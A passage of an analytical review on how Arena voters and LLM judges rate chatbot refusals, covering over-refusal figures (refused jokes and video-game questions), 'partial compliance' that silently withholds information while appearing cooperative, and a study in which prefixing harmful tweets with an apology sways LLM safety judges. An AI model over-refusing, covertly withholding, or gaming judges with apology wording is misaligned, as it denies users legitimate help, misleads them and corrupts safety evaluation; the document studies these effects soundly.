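Ethical refusals win 8% of the time, but one standard deviation of extra length is associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Refusals that resemble the prompt more closely also do slightly better. Pasch takes this as a sign that people appreciate refusals that address their request, explain the decision or suggest an alternative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews other user studies that support this reading, and reports that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to plain denials.

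Adding one sentence to a refusal would probably gain less than 9 points. That estimate is for an increase of one standard deviation in length, which Pasch appears to have calculated across all answers, including ordinary ones, which vary much more in length than refusals do. If so, a standard deviation is far more text than most refusals contain. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 15 points.

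For technical refusals, the estimated gain from an explanation is only 2.6 points, which Pasch can't distinguish from zero. The difference between this estimate and the one for ethical refusals is also small enough to be due to chance, so the results don't show that explanations help ethical refusals more than technical ones.

Some of the apparent benefit of length may come from classification errors. If the classifier mistakes a long, partly helpful answer for a refusal, that answer will tend to win more often than a real refusal. Length also doesn't show what the extra words contain, so a developer can't use these votes to decide whether to add a reason, an apology or a referral, such as a locksmith's phone number.

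### Flagged prompts

People might accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly harmful. To test this, Pasch ran the prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags content such as violence, hate, self-harm, sexual material and illegal activity.

| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
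| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Refusals of flagged prompts did better than refusals of unflagged ones, and Pasch concludes that voters penalise a refusal less when it has a clear justification. But these are raw rates, and the opposing model's response could also explain the difference. Both models are more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, which would lead to more ties and fewer losses even if voters disliked every refusal equally. A better test would compare flagged and unflagged prompts using only contests in which one model refused and the other gave an ordinary answer.

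The results for particular kinds of content are too unreliable to add much. Refusals had their highest win rate, 17%, on prompts flagged as hate, but that category has only 41 refusals, of which about seven won. Pasch also reports identical win, loss and tie rates for sexual and violent prompts, although one category has 42 refusals and the other 234. Two categories of illegal activity also have identical rates to each other. These matches may be copying errors.

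The filter did not flag 70% of the refused prompts. These included light-hearted jokes and requests for help with cheating in video games, which suggests a good deal of over-refusal. However, 70% isn't an estimate of the over-refusal rate, because the filter is an imperfect test of harm.

The filter can miss a harmful request that doesn't mention an obviously sensitive subject such as violence or hate. It might let through the question about getting into a neighbour's shed unnoticed. It can also flag a harmless request, such as one for a murder scene in a novel. Pasch adds that the right standard for sexual or violent material depends on the platform, the culture and whether children use the service. The true rate of over-refusal could therefore be higher or lower than 70%. The votes can't establish the true rate either, because a person who wants a harmful answer will vote for one.

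### An experiment with assigned motives

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by controlling the request, the motive behind it and the style of the response. They had GPT-4o write harmless-sounding questions and give each one a benign and a malicious motive. For "How do vaccines work?", the benign motive is a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one is a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful. Human annotators checked that the motives were clear, and the researchers chose 20 questions for the experiment.

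GPT-4o then wrote five responses to each question, ranging from a full answer to a one-line refusal. The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant used four chatbots and asked each one two questions, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious one. For half the participants, the chatbots answered the benign questions in full and withheld something from the malicious ones. For the other half, they did the reverse. Every participant saw each of the four ways of withholding an answer once.

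Participants rated each response from 1 to 7 on several scales. The table gives the averages implied by the published regression.

| Response | What it does | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information but no specifics, without any statement of refusal | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
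| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. People found a refusal more acceptable on every scale when it gave a reason, but they were still much less satisfied with it than with a vague answer.

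Zheng, Hu and colleagues recommend partial compliance to protect people without frustrating them. Part of its appeal may be that people don't notice what is missing. The response is designed to look cooperative without mentioning that it is withholding anything, yet participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. Outside an experiment, someone might act on the vague answer and only later find that it left out what they needed. The study collected ratings immediately after each response, so it couldn't measure that effect.

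Partial compliance also isn't a refusal in Pasch's scheme. A vague answer that states no concern or limitation would count as an ordinary response, so the good ratings of such answers don't show that Arena voters would tolerate a gently worded refusal.

### Did the motive matter?

Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude that the motive had a negligible effect on how people judged the responses. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether people felt the response provided as much as they expected. But participants gave both ratings at the same time, and someone annoyed with a response will probably rate it lower on both. The strong association therefore doesn't show that meeting expectations causes satisfaction.

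The researchers also report that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. Their regression can't support this claim. It has terms for the response, the motive, each combination of the two, and whether the response suited the motive, meaning a full answer to a benign question or a withheld answer to a malicious one. The response and the motive together determine whether they suit each other, so the data can't show how much of the effect belongs to each term.

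The total for each combination of motive and response doesn't have this problem, and the totals support the opposite conclusion. For a direct refusal, a malicious motive adds 0.47 points of satisfaction, but its combination with the refusal subtracts 0.61. In the benign case, satisfaction falls by a further 0.80 points because the response is unsuitable. People with malicious motives were therefore 0.47 − 0.61 + 0.80 = 0.66 points more satisfied with a direct refusal than people with benign motives were.

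By the same sum, people with malicious motives were 0.62 points more satisfied with an explained refusal and 0.21 points more satisfied with redirection. Motive made almost no difference to satisfaction with partial compliance, but people with malicious motives were 0.33 points less satisfied with a full answer. Because motive raised some ratings and lowered others, much of its effect cancels out in an overall average.

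Participants seem to have accepted open refusals somewhat more readily when they had a bad reason for asking, as Pasch inferred from the flagged prompts. Their motive had a small effect compared with the type of response. Even people with malicious motives rated their satisfaction at only about 2.4 after a direct refusal, and about 5.4 after a full answer.

The researchers screened every response for harmful content, so this preference doesn't mean that people want chatbots to assist with harm. For example, the person planning the speech against vaccines got, at most, a good explanation of how vaccines work.

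### Participants and voters

Arena voters differ from these participants in ways that could change how much they mind a refusal. The Arena doesn't pay its users or require them to register, according to the 2023 MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues. The participants in the experiment picked topics from a list and received an assigned question and motive. They were paid the same whether or not the chatbot helped, and the researchers couldn't verify that they stayed in role.

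Arena voters may mind refusals more than other judges do, since they wrote the prompt and wanted the answer. But they also chose to visit the Arena, and some may go there to see what models will refuse. Those visitors could be harsher or more forgiving than the general public.

The experiment gives better evidence of what causes dissatisfaction, because the researchers decided who got which response. Pasch's Arena data better reflect how people react when they make real requests, but don't show why they voted as they did. In both sources, people strongly prefer an answer to a refusal, and both sets of results are compatible with a benefit from explaining the refusal. Their effect sizes aren't comparable, because a rating of one response can't be converted into a chance of beating another.

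### What reward models made of partial compliance

Zheng, Hu and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the five kinds of response. They used their own questions and 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the four ways of withholding an answer, although participants liked it best. When the prompt included a malicious motive, several models ranked direct refusals highest.

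The researchers think this partly explains why the nine language models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than the other ways of withholding an answer. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model on these rewards to see whether its behaviour changed.

If human readers' preferences are the standard, the low scores for partial compliance are a bias. They may still be defensible on normative grounds, since a person who announces a malicious purpose could reasonably get a plain refusal, and a deliberately vague answer can mislead. But the reward models' rankings didn't follow one consistent standard. On CASE-Bench, two of the models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

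### How refusals have changed

The votes in Pasch's data all predate 2025, and the wording of refusals has changed a great deal since then. In August 2026, Li and colleagues published a taxonomy that covers the phrasing of refusals as well as their reasons. They drew on research into human conversation, where people usually soften a refusal with apologies, hedges or explanations to spare the other person embarrassment.

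Researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 3,200 responses. Two of the researchers had coded a sample of 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5.5 matched their agreed label for the reason in 94% of the refusals in that sample. In 70% of all refusals, the model called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. It gave no reason in 23%, cited its own rules in 6% and cited inability in 1%.

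The older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across the 16 models, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% provided an alternative.

Both GPT-4o's usual refusal and Claude Opus 4.6's would count as ethical refusals in Pasch's scheme. The 30-point gap therefore describes the mix of refusal styles that voters saw, and it may not hold for today's mix. More of the newer refusals contain reasons and practical help, so they should do better if voters mainly disliked short replies with nothing useful in them, but they could do worse if voters mainly disliked moral judgement.

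Li and colleagues worry about the second possibility, especially for prompts about suicide and self-harm. Around 40% of refusals in that group condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. They analysed only the text of the refusals, so their results don't show how people react to it. Pasch's second study doesn't show this either, because it reuses the votes from the first. To measure the penalty for current models, researchers would need votes on those models' refusals, with separate labels for a bare refusal, a moral reason and a useful alternative.

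## Are LLM judges kinder to refusals than people are?

In the most direct comparison so far, two LLM judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, rated ethical refusals more favorably than Arena voters did, and technical refusals about the same or less favorably. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a judge from 2026. The judges declare far fewer ties than the voters, so the raw win rates overstate the gap. The gap remains when ties are handled more carefully, and its cause is unknown.

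### The same contests with different judges

Pasch's second study, from May 2025, reuses the Arena contests and the refusal classifier from the first. Pasch gave each judge the prompt and the two answers without the models' names, using the pairwise instructions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published in 2023. The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie.

Pasch predicted that the LLM judges would rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do, because developers train these models to avoid harmful content. Pasch made no prediction for technical refusals. Earlier research had found that LLM judges favour answers that are neutral in tone, long and confident, and technical refusals are neutral but neither long nor confident.

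Each cell shows the percentage of contests won, lost and tied.

| Type of answer | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

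Ethical refusals won 8% of the time when people judged, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. People also preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, while both models did the opposite.

Pasch then ran the same least-squares regression for each rater, controlling for length, similarity to the prompt and the opposing answer's features. The coefficients below are percentage-point changes in the win rate.

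| Feature | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32.2 | −11.5 | −23.2 |
| Technical refusal | −20.0 | −19.8 | −29.4 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −6.3 | −4.9 | −10.6 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9.0 | −5.6 | −12.4 |
| One standard deviation more length | +10.8 | +5.8 | +13.5 |

GPT-4o penalised ethical refusals about a third as much as people did, but it penalised technical refusals almost exactly as much as they did. Llama also penalised ethical refusals less than people did, but its penalty for technical refusals was 9 points larger than theirs. Pasch calls the judges' milder treatment of ethical refusals "moderation bias".

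Pasch found no such pattern for disclaimers. GPT-4o penalized both kinds of disclaimer slightly less than people did, and Llama slightly more. The human figures need some caution because Pasch's text gives penalties of 6.6 to 9.8 points, while the table gives 6.3 and 9.0. The table also lists the same loss coefficient and standard error for both kinds, although one is almost five times as common as the other. At least one of those entries may be a copying mistake.

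Length counted in an answer's favor about half as much with GPT-4o as with voters. Refusals are short, so this alone would improve their record with GPT-4o, and the regression is meant to remove that advantage. Length counted more with Llama 3 70B than with voters, even though the model was instructed to ignore it. Llama 3 70B therefore differs from the six judges that Maia Polo and colleagues studied, all of which gave length less weight than people did.

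### What happens to the ties

A judge that avoids ties gives more wins to every kind of answer, including refusals, so part of the rise from 8% to 31% is unrelated to refusing. To account for this, the table either drops ties or counts each as half a win.

| Win rate | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals, ties dropped | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals, ties dropped | 26% | 31% | 27% |
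| Ethical refusals, ties as half a win | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusals, ties as half a win | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |

Under both methods, people still favour technical refusals and both judges still favour ethical ones. The size of the gap between judges and people depends heavily on the method. GPT-4o's win rate for ethical refusals is nearly four times the human rate if only outright wins count, 2.8 times if ties are left out, and 1.4 times if each tie counts as half a win.

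Dropping ties is flawed here because it leaves a different set of contests for each rater. Many of the contests that people call ties are probably between two refusals. If GPT-4o picks a winner in such a contest, one refusal wins and another loses, which pulls the win rate of refusals towards 50% even if GPT-4o never prefers a refusal to an answer. Counting ties as half avoids this, since two refusals share one point whatever the verdict.

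Tie-breaking could explain about half of the extra wins that ethical refusals got from GPT-4o compared with people. People tied 41% of the contests involving an ethical refusal, and GPT-4o tied 19%. If GPT-4o had matched the human totals but settled the other 22% of contests by coin toss, ethical refusals would have won 19% and lost 62%. They actually won 31% and lost 50%. For technical refusals, the same method of breaking most of the human ties at random predicts 28.5% wins and 58.5% losses, close to GPT-4o's actual 27% and 59%.

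With Llama as the judge, ethical refusals win 27% of the time, compared with the 21% that coin-tossing predicts, and technical refusals win 24%, compared with a predicted 31%. Llama thus favours ethical refusals fairly modestly, and it rates technical ones lower than coin-tossing predicts.

Pasch's regressions can be converted in the same way. If a tie is worth half a win, an answer's score is

½ + (win rate − loss rate) / 2,

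so the penalty is the average of the wins lost and the losses added. For ethical refusals, people took away 32.2 points of wins and added 26.9 points of losses, a penalty of about 30 points. The penalty is 9 points for GPT-4o and 20 for Llama. For technical refusals the three figures are 18, 19 and 27.

These converted penalties are probably the best basis for comparing the raters, because they take the opposing answer into account and ordinary answers start at just over 50% with all three raters. Measured by outright wins, people could hardly penalise anything by more than 36 points, because ordinary answers won only 36% of their votes.

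### What the missing model terms could change

None of these three regressions includes a term for each language model. Pasch's first study included these terms, so the human estimates can be compared with and without them.

| Change in human win rate, in points | Without model terms | With model terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32.2 | −37.5 |
| Technical refusal | −20.0 | −21.4 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −6.3 | −7.3 |
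| Technical disclaimer | −9.0 | −9.8 |
| One standard deviation more length | +10.8 | +7.9 |

The regression explains 6% of the variation in wins without the model terms and 13% with them. Adding the terms can raise the penalty for ethical refusals if the models that refuse most are otherwise better than average, because the regression then compares their refusals with their own better answers instead of with every model's answers. The coefficient for length falls because stronger models tended to write longer answers.

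Nobody has published estimates for the LLM judges that include terms for which model wrote each answer. For GPT-4o to match people, adding those terms would have to raise its penalty for ethical refusals from 11.5 points to 37.5, five times the change they made to the human estimate. Llama's penalty would have to rise by 14 points. Shifts that large seem unlikely, though the gap could well narrow a little. The terms would also account for any preference a judge has for models from its own family, which matters if those models wrote many of the ethical refusals.

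The comparison also doesn't account for formatting. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a model may format its refusals differently from its other answers, so the effect of style on a judge's ratings can be confused with the effect of refusing. Most refusals are probably plain text. If the two judges favor Markdown more than voters do, leaving formatting out would make them look harsher on refusals than they are, and the true gap for ethical refusals would be larger than the measured one.

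### Possible explanations

The judges probably notice when an answer is a refusal but rate it differently from voters. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) used the same two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to decide whether answers fulfilled a request. On 1,540 answers that an expert had also labelled, both models' labels closely matched the expert's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.89, so both models can recognise refusals when asked.

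A general preference for refusals doesn't fit the results either, since it would have helped technical refusals too. Random errors don't fit because a judge that often guessed, or often chose whichever answer came first, would push the win rates of both kinds of refusal towards 50%.

Moral language alone also seems insufficient to make the judge more lenient than people, because GPT-4o favored ethical disclaimers hardly more than people did. This evidence is weaker because the classifier saw few ethical disclaimers in training. The judge may be responding to what the answer contains. An answer can condemn gambling and still supply a betting formula, which a refusal would withhold.

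On that reading, GPT-4o may be penalizing the competing answer rather than rewarding the refusal. A win rate can't distinguish these possibilities, because the refusal wins either way. Pasch could have learned more by splitting the judges' verdicts by whether a moderation filter had flagged the prompt, as the first study did for human votes. If the judges were lenient only about refusals of flagged prompts, they would seem to be reacting to harmful requests. Leniency about refusals of jokes and video-game questions would be harder to defend.

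Three broader explanations remain.

Pasch's own explanation is that safety training rewards a model for declining harmful requests, and the model then treats the same behaviour as good when it judges other models' answers. This would explain why only ethical refusals benefited, and why judges from two companies both favoured them. But the study had no judge without safety training for comparison, and Pasch acknowledges that it didn't observe training at all. A cleaner test would have one model judge the same contests before and after its safety training.

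The judges' prompt lists qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy but not safety, so the judges weren't instructed to reward refusals. If anything, the list favours an answer that attempts the task. Different instructions might still produce a different gap. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, tells its judge to penalise refusals of harmless tasks, expect immediate refusal of harmful ones, and favour helpful completion in borderline cases. Running Pasch's contests with that instruction and with the original would show how much of the gap a prompt can remove.

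Arena voters judge answers to their own requests, whereas an LLM judge reads somebody else's. This might explain why the LLM judge favors refusals more, since a human onlooker might also be kinder to refusals than the person refused. But an onlooker with no stake in the request should be more forgiving of every unhelpful answer, including "I don't have access to real-time data", and GPT-4o judged such answers no more favorably than people did. The explanation works only if onlookers also think about third parties whom an answer could harm.

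Some human evidence comes from an experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, whose participants had no real use for the answers yet rated full answers as more ethically appropriate than refusals. But they were playing the asker, so they weren't quite onlookers. The obvious test is to show Pasch's contests to people who didn't write the prompts.

Users also differ in how they react to refusals. In seven of Kireyev's 13 main cases, a refusal lowered the chance of a further message by 3 to 17 points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. One estimate, for GPT-3.5-turbo, was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. This variation suggests that people's reaction to refusals, and therefore the gap Pasch found, could differ with another group of users.

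Pasch's data can rule out some simple explanations, such as the judge liking all refusals. They can't separate the effects of safety training, the instructions and the judge's position as an onlooker, because all three were the same in every comparison.

### An apology in front of an unchanged answer

Refusals have a recognisable wording, and a judge might respond to that wording even when the model hasn't refused. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) with 11 judges, again including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child abuse material. They asked the judges which answer in each pair was safer and allowed ties.

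Their main alteration added one sentence to the start of an answer, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this," and left the rest unchanged. In their example, the apology comes before a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Another alteration made the answer wordier by having a language model rephrase it, with instructions not to add information or change the meaning.

The researchers ran two tests. In the first, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original. In the second, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they altered all of its answers.

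| Judge | Apology, own copy | Apology, rival model | Wordier, own copy | Wordier, rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −9 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −22 | −2 |
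| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's abstract reports shifts of up to 98%, but that figure comes from pairs of answers that differ in little except an apology. Between answers from different models, the largest shift was 15 points, which is still enough to change which of two closely matched models looks safer.

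The apology probably works because safe answers so often begin with one. A judge that has learned to associate the two can treat an answer as safe because it opens with an apology, despite the tweets that follow. But the apology made almost no difference to Command R Plus's judgments, and Command R marked answers down for it.

Extra words had almost no effect in comparisons between rival models, and a friendly closing line offering more help moved win rates by at most 2 points. The order of the answers mattered more, moving win rates by up to 29 points depending on the judge. A test that kept the order fixed could easily mistake this effect for a preference about wording.

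The apology result does not clearly explain Pasch's gap. GPT-4o was more drawn to apologies than Llama was, and it was also more lenient towards ethical refusals, but two judges are too few to establish a pattern. In Pasch's data, GPT-4o gave no special credit to technical refusals, which often apologise too. The judges also had to choose the safer answer in one study and the better answer in the other, and an apology may count for much more when the question is safety.

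Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's result is a bias by the equal-substance standard, since the apology leaves the harmful content in place. But they didn't ask people to compare the altered answers, so the result doesn't show that LLM judges are more easily swayed by an apology than people are.

### What a jury of judges can repair

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a jury of the larger model from each family, a jury of the smaller models, and a hand-picked trio of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the trio partly because its members had opposite biases. In comparisons between rival models, Llama favoured the answer shown first by 18 points, and Claude favoured the one shown second by 16.

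The trio was less sensitive to alterations than the other juries and much less sensitive than most single judges, but it still reacted to apologies and to order. A majority vote cancels biases that differ between judges but not those that most of them share. Two of the trio's three members tend to favor the apologetic copy, and whenever both choose it, they outvote Command R Plus.

The juries agreed with people about as often as the best single judges did. The trio agreed with trained human annotators on 70% of pairs, and Llama 3 70B alone agreed on 71%. Command R Plus was among the least sensitive to wording but agreed with the annotators on only 62%. A developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would have picked Llama, which strongly preferred apologies.

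Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee different biases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of how models handle risky prompts, uses judges from the Llama and Qwen families to reduce the risk of "circular bias from shared safety calibration". The precaution is sensible, but Pasch's two judges also came from different companies and both favoured ethical refusals.

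*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar limit for models built to detect harmful content. It compared four such models' judgments with thousands of human labels on chatbot answers to adversarial prompts. On average, the models did little better than chance. Combining them didn't help much, and they sometimes agreed almost unanimously while contradicting the human labels.

Those figures are for hard cases. The researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would probably classify correctly. The models also decided whether a single answer was harmful, rather than choosing between two. The study therefore doesn't measure moderation bias, but it weakens the defence that a judge favours refusals because it is good at recognising harm.

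### Why the gap doesn't show who is right

The judges are biased if human readers' preferences are the standard. But as Pasch points out, refusals can serve a purpose that the person asking doesn't value, for example on a service used by children.

A judge can be right to favour a refusal that the voter rejects, because the neighbour whose shed is at risk has no vote. Pasch's averages combine harmful requests like that one with harmless ones, and without separating the two, we can't tell how often the judges were right to rate refusals higher than voters did.

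*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for correcting judges after the fact. It defines bias as the gap between a judge's confidence and human choices within a group of comparisons. If a judge is on average 70% confident that an ethical refusal is the better answer, but people choose the refusal 10% of the time, the bias is 60 points. The method learns from human votes to adjust the judge's confidence until such gaps are small in every group and at every level of confidence. The paper proves a tighter limit on the remaining bias when a group is named in advance than when the method has to discover it from the text.

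They name groups for position, length and model family, but don't test refusals. A developer could add ethical refusals as another group, and the judge would then predict Arena votes better. It would also learn to prefer an answer that helps someone remove a neighbour's padlock over one that refuses. That is an improvement if the judge is meant to forecast votes. To build a judge that enforces a safety policy, the developer would need labels from people who were applying that policy.

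### Judges from 2026

Most studies of newer judges don't test for moderation bias. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, covers answer order, length and model family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* has about 14.3 million judge verdicts, but each classifies a single answer rather than choosing between two. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify refusals but didn't test whether it preferred them. So there is no published evidence on whether moderation bias persists in newer judges.

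LLM judges' leniency towards refusals, compared with people's, could have grown or shrunk. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely apologise when they refuse, so a judge that scores refusals higher for apologising would have less reason to favour them. But more of the newer refusals give a moral reason, and a judge that rewards explicit concern about harm might score them higher than the old ones.

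Anyone repeating Pasch's comparison will also have to deal with judges that refuse to rate some items. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none. Kireyev needed a second model to label refusals because OpenAI's content filter blocked some requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary chatbots partly because sending them harmful prompts often led to account suspensions.

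The problem was tiny in Pasch's study. The GPT-4o regression has 38 fewer contests than the others, for reasons the paper doesn't give. Even if every answer in those contests had been an ethical refusal, those answers would make up less than 3% of the ethical refusals. A stricter judge could leave out many more contests, and those would be the ones where ethical refusals occur.

*JudgeSense* deals with missing verdicts by reporting the best and worst cases. Suppose a judge gives no verdict in 25% of the contests that include an ethical refusal, and the refusal wins 30% of the rest. If the refusal would have lost every contest without a verdict, its overall win rate is 22.5%. If it would have won them all, the rate is 47.5%. That 25-point range is wider than the gap Pasch found between GPT-4o and people.

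## Does it matter whether an answer resembles the prompt, its rival or the judge's own writing?

An answer can resemble the prompt, the rival answer, the judge's own writing, or typical language-model training text. Each of these four similarities could affect an LLM judge's verdict, and they are easy to confuse. For example, a judge might favour a refusal because it reads like something the judge would have written.

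Similarity to the prompt has little effect on Arena voters' preferences overall, though it helps refusals slightly. It matters more to LLM judges, which also favour answers from their own model family by several percentage points. Human annotators tend to prefer typical text. For refusals, researchers have directly measured only the effect of similarity to the prompt.

| The answer resembles | How to measure it | A stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") |
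|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Overlap in meaning between prompt and answer | Low, because it never mentions the request |
| The rival answer | Overlap in meaning between the two answers | High if the rival also refuses, otherwise low |
| The judge's own writing | Authorship, shared mistakes, or how well the judge predicts the text | Probably high if the judge refuses in similar words |
| Typical text | How well a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, predicts the text | Unknown |

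### Similarity to the prompt

Pasch measures overlap in meaning with a small language model that converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If u is the prompt's embedding and v the answer's,

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the arrows the lists represent, so only their directions matter. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point almost the same way and score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0.

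The score reflects whether an answer shares the question's subject, not whether it helps, so a refusal such as "I can't tell you how to get a cheap padlock off a garden shed" would probably score high on the shed question.

Among human voters, answers one standard deviation higher in similarity had a win rate only 0.4 points higher, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. The difference was 3.3 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 3.8 with Llama 3 70B. Length mattered about 27 times as much as similarity for voters, but less than twice as much for GPT-4o. The model judges' instructions mention relevance, which may explain some of the gap between them and the voters.

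These regressions have no model terms, but adding them for the human votes changed little, raising the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 points.

Stock refusals score low on similarity, so a preference for similar answers should make the judges harsher on refusals than voters are. That preference therefore can't explain why Pasch found the judges more lenient than voters towards ethical refusals.

Similarity mattered more to voters when the answer was a refusal. The table shows the change in percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity, from Pasch's regressions with model terms.

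| Answer being judged | Its own similarity: wins / losses | Its rival's similarity: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | +0.6 / −1.1 | −1.2 / +1.3 |
| Ethical refusals | +1.6 / −2.3 | −1.1 / +3.6 |
| Technical refusals | +2.5 / −3.3 | −4.7 / +3.7 |

Ethical refusals win only 8% of the time, so an extra 1.6 percentage points raises their win rate by a fifth. Most ordinary answers are already on topic, so voters learn little from how closely one resembles the prompt. Among refusals, the resemblance distinguishes a stock phrase from a reply that mentions the subject of the prompt, such as a padlock.

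The rival's similarity to the prompt mattered at least as much as the refusal's own. A technical refusal's win rate was 4.7 points lower when its rival was closer to the prompt, after controlling for whether the rival refused. Perhaps a rival that stays on the subject is more likely to contain the information the refusal said was unavailable. Developers can't choose the rival, so they can achieve only part of these effects by rewording a refusal. Nobody has published the same breakdown for LLM judges, so it's unclear whether their stronger preference for similarity extends to tailored refusals.

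### Similarity between the two answers

If two answers are nearly the same, we would expect judges to declare more ties, and to choose more arbitrarily when ties aren't allowed. The best evidence is indirect. Tang and colleagues studied about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets, in which 30% to 40% of contests were ties. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If other prompts tied 35% of the time, the easiest would tie about 48% of the time.

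Tang and colleagues didn't measure how similar the answers were. Two answers can tie because they are the same, as when two models asked for the capital of France both write "Paris", or because both are correct, as with two proofs that share hardly a sentence.

They did find that draws were about equally common whether two models' *ratings* were close or far apart, except in the tenth of contests with the largest gaps, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely. Rating systems nevertheless treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, forecasts of later votes improved by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain came from ignoring draws.

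Choices between equally good answers can also be inconsistent. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human ratings and preferences, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In the rest, a forced choice would probably have been mostly noise. Equally helpful answers aren't necessarily worded alike, but near-copies are presumably the extreme case of equal helpfulness.

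Near-copies should be most common among refusals, since two models may decline in almost the same words. Pasch's regression explains only 2% of the variation in ties across all contests, but 42% among contests with an ethical refusal, probably because two refusals so often tie. It is unclear whether voters call a tie because the refusals are alike or because both are useless. Contests between a bare refusal and one that gives a reason and a referral would help separate these explanations, because the two answers differ in wording but neither does what the user asked.

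### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that picks its own answers may simply be the better writer. Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out.

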